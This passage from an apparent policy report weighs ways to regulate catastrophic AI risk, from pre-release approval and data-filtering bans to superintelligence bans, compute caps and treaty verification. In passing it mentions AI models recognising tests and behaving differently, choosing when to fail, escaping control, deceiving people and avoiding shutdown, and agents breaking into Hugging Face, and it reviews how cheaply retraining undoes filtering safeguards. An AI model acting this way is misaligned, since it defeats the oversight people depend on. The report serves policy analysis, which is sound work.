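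Testing is still needed because a single dangerous failure can refute a safety case. Proving safety also requires some reason, such as a physical limit on what the model can send out, to expect good results outside the tests.

### The comparison with drugs and nuclear reactors

Supporters of approval often point to medicine. In the United States, a company that wants to try a new drug on people must first file its plans with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Selling the drug requires a separate approval, and the company must wait for it even if the FDA misses its target date. The American AI Security Act would let a developer go ahead if the government missed its target date.

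Drugs are approved on limited evidence. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a certain side effect, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. Regulators can accept that uncertainty because a rare side effect harms patients one at a time, and doctors can report it before it has harmed very many. An AI catastrophe could do most of its damage in one event, to people who never used the model. An AI model might also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug cannot do.

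Nuclear regulation is a closer match because reactor accidents, like AI catastrophes, could do enormous harm and are too rare for testing to show how likely they are. As in a safety case, engineers list the sequences of failures that could melt the reactor's core, estimate the chance of each failure, and combine the results. But their estimates draw on long records of how often pumps, valves and backup generators break down, and developers have no such records for the parts of a neural network. Unlike a reactor, an AI system might also choose when to fail, and its owner can substantially change what it does by connecting new software.

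AI regulators could quickly copy either system's procedures, including an independent reviewer and refusal by default, but reproducing the decades of measurement behind them would take much longer.

### A ban or a formality

Critics of approval argue that no developer could meet an honest standard today, because nobody can show that a highly capable model will behave well in every situation. The regulator would then have to either refuse every application, which amounts to a ban, or accept weak arguments, which makes approval a formality. An agency would face strong pressure to accept them, especially if it was short of staff, because billions of dollars of investment would depend on each decision.

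Approval could also gradually become a formality. A regulator that can't measure absolute risk might instead ask whether a new model is much more dangerous than those already on sale. If it tolerated a 10 percent increase each time, ten successive approvals would multiply the risk by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰) without any single decision looking reckless.

A regulator can approve a particular use of a model instead of the model as a whole. Suppose a developer wants to offer a model to 50 vetted organizations, on its own servers, with full logs and a tested way to cut off access within an hour. Much of that safety case can rest on ordinary security, which inspectors can check now. Serving the whole public requires a stronger argument about what the model can and will do, and publishing the weights requires the strongest, because the developer cannot add safeguards afterward. Developers of many less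 capable models could get approval by showing that the models cannot cause catastrophic harm. On this report's scale for dependence on safety science, approval for a narrow, reversible use rates medium, while approval of a highly capable model for general release rates high.

Part of the objection still holds for the most capable models. An honest regulator would keep some of them in restricted use, perhaps for years, and a legislature should pass the rule only if it is willing to accept that. The restrictions would give companies a strong financial reason to fund better safety science, but also a reason to lobby for a weaker standard, and lobbying would probably be cheaper.

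Emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act avoid an accidental ban, but the lack of reliable ways to assess a model's safety weakens them too. If nobody can prove that a model is safe, proving that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk may be just as difficult. Officials could act after an alarming incident or a test that produced clear evidence of danger, but they could do little about a dangerous model that was hard to assess.

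### Models in use before release

A rule that starts at release does not apply while a developer trains a model and uses it internally. Broadband Breakfast notes that OpenAI had not released the model in the Hugging Face breach. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, lists other dangers of this stage: outsiders could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, and the model could escape before training is complete or speed up AI research until people can no longer follow it.

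Requiring approval before release might even make some of these dangers worse. During a 60-day review, a developer would lose sales but could keep using the model to develop its successor. A blocked release would also free computing power for that work, since customers and researchers compete for the same chips. The gap between the company's private models and the older ones available to the public would then widen.

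Several recent proposals would therefore begin earlier. OpenAI said in September 2026 that safety cases should precede frontier training runs. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that is stricter than his company's October draft. The outline includes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the experts California Governor Newsom convened recommended independent safety testing through training, development and deployment.

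A safety case written before training cannot include tests of the finished model. The developer would have to predict the model's abilities from those of smaller models, show that its safeguards would hold even if the prediction were too low, and name the results that would make it stop. It could then update the case at checkpoints during training. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a report whenever "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a set factor. In 2025, AI companies' own frameworks called for new evaluations after a twofold increase at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. Over a 64-fold increase, that would mean six checkpoints for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and two for Google DeepMind. More frequent checkpoints reduce the chance that an unexpected ability appears between them, but each one takes time.

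Internal use is also harder to police than a public product launch. The law would have to define when testing ends and use begins. It could, for example, count any task outside an isolated test site as use, including help with the company's own research. Inspectors would then need access to the company's computer logs. Amodei's outline would place independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", and Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for a law requiring independent monitors at every company. These evaluators or monitors could see whether engineers had started using a model awaiting approval, but they would need the same evidence as the regulator to judge whether it was safe.

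## Bans on particular capabilities and uses

A legislature could ban only the capabilities, releases or uses it considers dangerous, without judging whole models as an approval regime must. A capability ban forbids anyone to build a model that can, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen. A release ban lets developers build that model but forbids them to offer it to the public, or only to publish its weights. A use ban forbids people to use AI for a stated purpose, such as launching nuclear weapons, regardless of what the model can do.

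Capability bans depend most on safety science, because enforcing them requires knowing what a model can do and how to remove an ability. With a release ban, officials can easily see whether a company has published a model, but they still have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. Use bans depend least on safety science, since legislators can define a use by what people do. But use bans also do the least about the worst dangers, because terrorists willing to start a pandemic won't obey a rule about software, and courts can't punish an AI system that has escaped control.

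### Can a developer leave an ability out?

Developers have four main ways to keep a model from giving dangerous help. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data. After training, they can try "unlearning", which adjusts the weights to suppress what the model has learned. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to decline certain requests. Separate filters can check users' requests and the model's answers. Only data filtering and unlearning aim to remove the ability itself, so developers would have to rely on them to comply with a capability ban.

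Refusals and filters can fail even when a model runs on its developer's own servers, and they offer little protection once the weights are public. Models can also refuse too much. Curl and Rozenshtein cite a benchmark on which models sometimes refused clearly safe requests that merely mentioned a sensitive subject.

Rathi and Radford (2026) review the evidence on unlearning in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and conclude that current methods fail after a few steps of further training, because a model does not store an ability in a form that developers can cleanly remove. Unlearning can also make a model worse at ordinary science, because dangerous and harmless tasks share many of the same weights, according to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026).

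Filtering has the best results so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion weights, on different data. They searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Their strong filter discarded any document with at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the main training set. A gentler version, used only in the last phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and discarded those it classified as dangerous. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

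The researchers then tested the models on harmless biology questions that served as a proxy for weapons knowledge. A model could score 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also used a harder format in which a model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

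To test whether the filtered models would stay ignorant, the researchers retrained them on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted over ten times as much retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training. But they could still use the relevant information when the researchers supplied it with the question. Combining filtering with a safeguard added after training helped with this, though no combination withstood every attack.

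### How durable is the ignorance?

The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker with a suitable dataset and the skill to use it could reverse the safeguard for less than $100 in computing costs. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the amount of retraining is not large, but think the data may be the real obstacle. Their fairly harmless dataset and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, a price that would stop most amateurs. However, only one person has to pay it, because they can publish the retrained model for everybody else.

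Maiwald and colleagues tested the effect of removing viral proteins, whose sequences are in public databases, from the training data of protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion weights with and without the viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Most of the average drop in performance came from one family of viruses, and for several others the drop was close to zero or too uncertain to establish. Restoring the largest model's lost performance cost $47 to $79.

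Rathi and Radford tried to make filtering stronger, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserves the useful parts of a page. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

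In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by adjusting the weights at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, a model with about a billion weights needed 100,000 tokens of medical retraining after document filtering, 230,000 after token filtering and 2.09 million after their method. The last figure is a twentyfold improvement over document filtering, but it is still only about a ten-thousandth of the text in the original training.

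The factor of 7,000 for token filtering is therefore a poor measure of durability. It compares models before anyone tampers with them, and a model with very little knowledge can still learn quickly. A regulator deciding whether a company may publish weights needs to know how hard it is to restore the ability. None of these studies tested cyber skills or a model anywhere near the size of today's largest.

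### Why dangerous skills are hard to separate from useful ones

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless knowledge in biology share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures. A scientist designing a vaccine needs to know how a virus enters cells, and some gene therapies use modified viruses to carry genes into patients. A stricter filter removes more dangerous documents but also more useful ones, a trade-off that *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls inevitable. The loss of useful knowledge can be modest. In the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained with their method, errors rose far more on medical questions than on biology questions, and least on general ones.

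*Beyond Data Filtering* tries to avoid the trade-off by steering dangerous knowledge into a dedicated part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. A developer could also keep the complete version for trusted users and release the one without that knowledge. This might suit a vaccine laboratory better than a ban on the knowledge, but someone could steal the complete version.

Cyber skills may be even harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents. Finding flaws in software, however, depends heavily on general programming skill, which a model learns from a huge amount of ordinary code. Removing this ability might therefore require making the model a poor programmer, which few customers would accept.

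The Chinese companies Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive cyber functions of recent models before releasing them, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Xiaojian Li, who founded a Chinese AI safety company, told them that removing offensive material from training is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but that no current method eliminates the risk.

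Researchers disagree about whether filtering dangerous material out of training data could make a model less safe. *Mark, Don't Erase* cites work suggesting that a model needs some exposure to such material to recognize and refuse dangerous requests. But Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues suggest these results may differ because filtering suits factual knowledge but not tendencies such as producing toxic language. If they are right, a filtering rule could help against biological misuse but would do little about a model that tends to deceive its supervisors.

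A law that restricts what a model may learn also sets a precedent. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of alignment methods, warns that data filtering lets whoever controls it suppress information selectively. A government could use the same tools to suppress political history. Such a law might also violate the US First Amendment. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the Supreme Court has treated creating and disseminating information as speech, so courts could closely review limits on training data.

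### Forbidding the publication of weights

A ban on publishing a model's weights limits who can have them but leaves the model's capabilities intact. Nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints.

China's government has proposed AI export controls with unusually concrete thresholds. On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's export-control list. The rule would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a license to export the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the restricted technologies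 would include the weights of advanced models. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) lists three thresholds: 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation, two trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Press accounts differ on whether the rule would apply only to models trained on data that Beijing considers important. The ministries accepted comments until November 15.

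The computation and size thresholds cover different models. If a model with two trillion weights used all of them at each step, training it on ten trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and both thresholds would apply. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at each step. If this one used a tenth, the same training would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and only the size threshold would apply. A leaderboard threshold stays useful longer than a fixed number because it rises as models improve, but companies could avoid it by staying off the leaderboards.

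The exemptions might matter more than the thresholds. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, and open-source projects could get licenses automatically when they register. Foreigners could still use many Chinese models over the internet. The ministries might learn a lot about open releases while stopping few of them. Companies have had to register covered exports since the day the draft appeared, so officials will have information before they decide what to license.

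China's commerce ministry says it wants to keep AI out of the hands of malicious groups and under human control. Analysts think it also wants to protect a strategic asset. That reading fits several of the proposed export bans, which cover models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve defense or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would also prohibit exports of tools that generate malicious code but only restrict exports of tools that discover vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). This distinction will be hard to apply, because security testers often write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real.

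### The case for open weights

A ban on publishing weights would hinder safety research. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open models allow more open research and testing. Safety researchers need such access to study methods like filtering. The paper lists 16 unsolved technical problems in making open models safe, and a ban would take away some of the models outsiders could use to work on them.

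Open models also help defenders. A hospital can search its own software for flaws on its own computers, without sending private code to an AI company. Nobody can cut off its access, whereas foreign users of two Anthropic models lost theirs in June. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models can stop a government from interfering with access to information. If only a few companies hold the strongest models, those companies and their governments gain power over everybody who depends on those models.

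Publishing a model's weights also increases competition, because any firm with servers can offer the model and prices fall toward the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. AI companies want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security. The institute suggests granting it to companies that commit to publishing capable models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. This plan would need reliable evaluations that include tests of what a model could do after someone tampered with it.

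Hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries, according to research by the security company CrowdStrike that Ding and Anderson cite. This shows that criminals use open models, but not how much less they would have achieved with other tools. A ban in one country would lose much of its effect if companies elsewhere kept publishing similarly capable models.

The case for open models is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. Open models help defenders find software flaws, which they can often fix within days or weeks. Nobody can repair the human immune system that quickly. A rule could therefore let developers openly release models with strong programming skills after a delay, but require them to keep models with strong virology skills private until other protections, such as screening of DNA orders, work much better.

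US courts may limit any such rule. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. Courts generally expect licensing systems that restrict speech to provide clear standards, quick decisions and prompt judicial review. An agency could meet those conditions if the law used a computing threshold, but a vague standard of danger would make this much harder.

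### Staged release of cyber functions

A developer can also keep a model's weights private and offer different users different functions. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which it had classified as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic had earlier offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations, for defensive work.

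Z.AI, a Chinese company, used a related method for its open model GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson report that it looked for vulnerabilities and warned the affected organizations before publishing the weights. This gives defenders a head start, but the developer cannot add restrictions later if the warnings are not enough.

A legislature could make these voluntary practices mandatory. If a model exceeded a stated score on a cyber evaluation, its developer would have to restrict the advanced functions to users whose identity and purpose it had checked, and log their activity. One possible threshold is whether the model can take over all of AISI's simulated company network, which gives a yes-or-no result. As with any testing mandate, the law would need to specify a minimum testing effort. The rule rates medium for dependence on safety science, because ordinary identity checks and logs provide some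 protection even if the model's refusals are imperfect.

The advantage would be temporary. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. Once an open model could do the same things, restrictions on the closed one would mainly inconvenience honest customers. Defenders would have to repair their systems before then, which they could do only if they had access to the closed model. A voluntary program might favor large companies and make small hospitals and the volunteers who maintain widely used software wait. A law could reserve places for them and let rejected applicants appeal.

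Staged release also leaves out the developer's own use, the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest example of a use ban that bears directly on catastrophic risk concerns nuclear launch. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December, the annual US defense authorization act declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

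Neither measure is a full prohibition. The joint statement is not a binding treaty and provides for no inspections, and the American provision sets policy without creating a penalty. A 2023 bill from Senator Ed Markey and three House members would have gone further by barring federal money for any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control.

A government can enforce this rule on its own forces without advances in safety science. An inspector can trace the launch procedure and confirm that no order takes effect until authorized people act, even if nobody understands the AI systems used elsewhere in the military. Checking another country's procedure is difficult because that country will keep it secret. Still, each government has its own reasons to comply, since no leader wants to lose control of the arsenal.

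The rule covers only the final decision. Suppose an AI system reports an incoming attack and recommends a response, and the president has ten minutes to choose. The president would formally be in control but would have little time to question the report or the recommendation. A broader rule could require two independent warnings, at least one from sensors and software that did not use AI. Engineers could check for that separation too, although the added safety would depend on how reliable the non-AI system was.

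### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a longer list of bans in Article 5, which has applied since February 2, 2025. The original list has eight entries, and companies that violate it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Six entries restrict ways of sorting or watching people:

- scoring people on their social behavior or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment;
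- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone;
- building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images;
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, with some exceptions;
- using biometric data to infer sensitive traits such as religion;
- identifying people live in public places for law enforcement, with some exceptions.

The other two forbid harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The EU has since added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2, 2026.

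Few of these practices could cause mass death or a loss of control over AI. The ban on manipulation is the most relevant to these risks, because a misaligned system might deceive people to gain access or avoid a shutdown. But Article 5 covers manipulation only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to people, and officials would probably learn of it after it happened. The surveillance bans would matter more to a legislator who counts permanent tyranny as a catastrophe, since a government that could watch everyone would be very hard to remove.

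The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so Article 5 would not stop an army from automating a nuclear launch. The Act addresses catastrophic risk mainly in other articles, which require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

Some critics of capability rules would prefer more laws like Article 5. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who argues that governments should regulate the applications of general-purpose technologies, not the technologies. Regulating applications works well with institutions that want to obey the law, such as employers and police forces. It adds little against someone building a biological weapon, because that is already a serious crime.

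### Narrow bans with a measurable trigger

Legislators could make a capability ban more practical by regulating a model's training data instead of its outputs. They could forbid developers to train frontier models on hazardous documents named in a confidential list, and inspectors could search the training data for those documents. This would be a large change from present practice. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering their data, but none said exactly what they had removed or how they had checked the result. The rule would not guarantee that the finished model lacked the hazardous knowledge, since it might learn the same facts from other sources or from a user.

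The table grades this idea alongside the other narrow bans.

| What the law would forbid | Trigger | Measurable now? | Dependence on safety science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a model that gives novices material help with a pathogen | Uplift | No | High |
| Training on listed hazardous documents | Contents of the training data | Yes, with access to the data | Medium |
| Publishing weights above a computing or size threshold | Publication and a simple count | Yes | Low |
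| Offering advanced cyber functions to unvetted users | Score on a cyber evaluation | Partly | Medium |
| Launching nuclear weapons without human action | Launch procedure | Yes, at home; hardly at all abroad | Low |
| Most Article 5 practices | What people do with the system | Mostly | Low |

The ban on publishing weights has a simple trigger and would affect the widest range of misuse, but it would burden researchers and small companies the most. Because a fixed threshold goes out of date, Congress could make the ban expire after two years unless it voted to renew it. Exempting a model before then would require showing that it stayed safe after tampering, which the filtering studies suggest few developers could do for a model with dangerous skills.

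## Bans on superintelligence and halts to development

A ban on superintelligence would limit how capable AI may become overall, rather than prohibit one dangerous ability, and it would apply whatever tests or safeguards a developer offered. Nobody has built superintelligence, so legislators would have to define a system that doesn't exist and stop developers before they reach it. Some people therefore also propose halting the training of all models above a certain size, including many that are probably harmless.

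### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of "advanced" AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the act on September 23, 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both versions went to committee, and neither has become law.

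The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would therefore cover the trillion-weight model that, at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, falls below the states' threshold. The House bill counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not avoid the pause by switching number formats. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year.

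During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Read strictly, this rule would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw, so the law would need a clear exception for repairs.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. This approval regime would replace the pause even if no one had yet learned to control more capable systems. A president could end the pause early by filling the posts quickly and issuing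 weak rules, or prolong it by leaving some posts empty.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies would face forced dissolution, which Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls the "corporate death penalty". The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built. That power might come too late, because a system able to disempower humanity might also be able to prevent its own destruction.

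The bill would therefore intervene earlier, by banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists three: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Banning these raises the same difficulties as other capability bans. Models have already deceived people in tests, and a programming assistant that can edit its own settings arguably modifies its own functions. Unless the department set minimum levels for each characteristic, the ban could cover many models already in use.

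### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a UK Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI also advised on the American bill, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*.

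The British definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". It does not compare AI with human intelligence. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict precursors, meaning resources and inputs that could contribute to superintelligence. These precursors would be easier to police than the American ones, because chips and data are easier to inspect than a capacity for deception.

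Penalties under the UK bill to ban superintelligent AI could include large fines or imprisonment, and the bill would require the government to seek a global ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers support the bill, but the government says it is not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

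### Could a court or a laboratory apply the definitions?

The American sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence in September. Their September 3 summary covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance. The bill was still "forthcoming" then, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The September 23 release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered only AI that exceeds human performance. Press accounts of the introduced bill also use "exceeds", including the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

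The table adds the definition in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the approval bill from 2025, as Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarizes it.

| Source | Comparison with humans | Other test | What a system must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| American summary, September 3 | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Either |
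| American release, September 23 | Exceeds humans across most domains | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government | Either |
| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Matches or exceeds humans across most domains | Can work alone for long periods and potentially modify itself to escape control | Both |
| British bill | None | Can seriously damage national security by defeating human authorities | The one test |

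The September 3 wording is so broad that it might cover models already on sale. A chatbot that translates, summarizes, writes code and passes exams as well as a typical adult arguably matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. The summary also included systems that can "easily be modified" to reach that level, but did not define "easily". A propaganda program might even qualify as "undermining" the government, though the later release omits that word.

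The later wording is narrower but still doesn't specify which humans to compare the AI with. Suppose a laboratory tests a model in 100 domains. It beats the median adult in 90, the median professional in 40 and the world's best expert in five. The model therefore exceeds humans in most domains when compared with the median adult, but not when compared with the median professional. The result also depends on how the laboratory divides up the domains. If it counted each programming language separately, a model that was good only at programming would exceed humans in a much larger share of them.

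An agency could fix these problems by publishing a list of domains and choosing a human standard. That would give it a measurable trigger, but a system's score might be weak evidence of whether it could escape control. The disempowerment test addresses the danger more directly but is harder to apply, since nobody can safely let a system try to overthrow a government. Evaluators would have to infer the answer from results on hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and there is no accepted method for doing that.

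Prosecutors would face a further problem, because US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. A recklessness standard would help them somewhat, because they could try to show that an executive knew of a serious risk of creating superintelligence and went ahead. But a laboratory still couldn't tell beforehand where the line was. Cautious companies might stop far below it, while less cautious ones could argue that their next model wouldn't reach it. Both versions of the American definition therefore rate high for dependence on safety science, as does the British one.

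### A cap on computation

Legislators could avoid having to define superintelligence by capping the computation anyone may use to train a model. The cap works as a substitute for a capability limit if training a superintelligent model takes more computation than the cap allows. Like any fixed compute threshold, it becomes less effective as engineers find ways to get the same capability from less computation.

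If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a model that now needs C₀ operations will need only

C₀ / gᵗ

after *t* years. With threefold yearly improvement, a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁶ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, after three years. With sixfold improvement, it would take 10²⁶ / 216, or about 4.6 × 10²³. A cap fixed at 10²⁵ would stop that model today but allow it in three years at either rate.

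Estimates of the rate vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about five to 14 months. That is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year, with an interval of about 1.8 to 5.3 times. Over three years, the low and high ends of that interval would reduce the computation needed by factors of about 6 and about 150. The study measured how well models predict text, so its estimate may not hold for other abilities.

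The table shows how many chips a violator would need to train the model in 100 days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, achieves roughly that rate in training.

| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed after three years | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,000 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
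| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

A site with 29,000 of these chips uses around 40 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice. A site with 130 uses about 200 kilowatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. The government could lower the cap every year to keep up with gains in efficiency, as the American bill would allow. But it would have to estimate how fast efficiency improves, and each reduction would bring more small laboratories and universities under the rule. A cap can therefore delay dangerous models for some years, but it gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts.

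### What a halt has to control

Halting dangerous AI development would take more than a cap on training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) considers restrictions on training new models, improving existing ones after their main training, and running models on a large scale.

Large training runs are the easiest to control because they need thousands of closely connected chips. Governments could require owners to register large data centers and verify the registrations using electricity data, satellite images and site visits. They could start with existing methods, though few countries have enough inspectors who understand AI hardware.

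Improving a model after its initial training takes less computation and is harder to detect. A developer can make a model much better at programming by having it attempt many problems and reinforcing the successful attempts. Most of the computation goes into generating answers, so from outside it looks like ordinary service to customers. An inspector would need to examine the software and check whether the model's weights had changed.

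Running a model can also add to the danger. A company that could no longer train larger models might use thousands of copies of its current one to look for more efficient training methods. Banning all large-scale use would stop this, but it would also shut down services that hospitals and businesses depend on. A narrower ban on automated AI research would require inspectors to distinguish that research from ordinary programming, possibly without reading customers' private data. The tools for overseeing how models are run are less ready than those for the other two activities.

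Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check what chips have been used for. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training and records the data used between them. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats that part of the training on trusted computers and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. A mismatch means that the developer's account was false. If the developer has falsified a share *f* of the intervals, and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is

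1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 10 percent of the intervals are falsified, 30 checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing the fraud. If only 1 percent are, the chance falls to 26 percent, and the inspector would need about 300 checks to reach 95 percent.

This method can reveal lies only about chips that inspectors know of. Suppose the world has ten million AI chips as fast as the H100, and 1 percent of them are missing from the register. A country that held those 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Accurate records of chip production and sales therefore matter at least as much as checks on declared sites.

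### Two treaty designs

Advocates of a halt generally want a treaty, because one country's law would not stop developers elsewhere. According to Mynet, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told reporters that only international agreements could solve this problem.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence until people had developed adequate protections, which could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor smaller ones. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in registered facilities where inspectors could check their use.

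The arithmetic behind the 16-chip limit is reasonable, though the limit looks extreme. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But if efficiency then improved 27-fold, the same chips could train an equally capable model in just over two months. The draft would therefore also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

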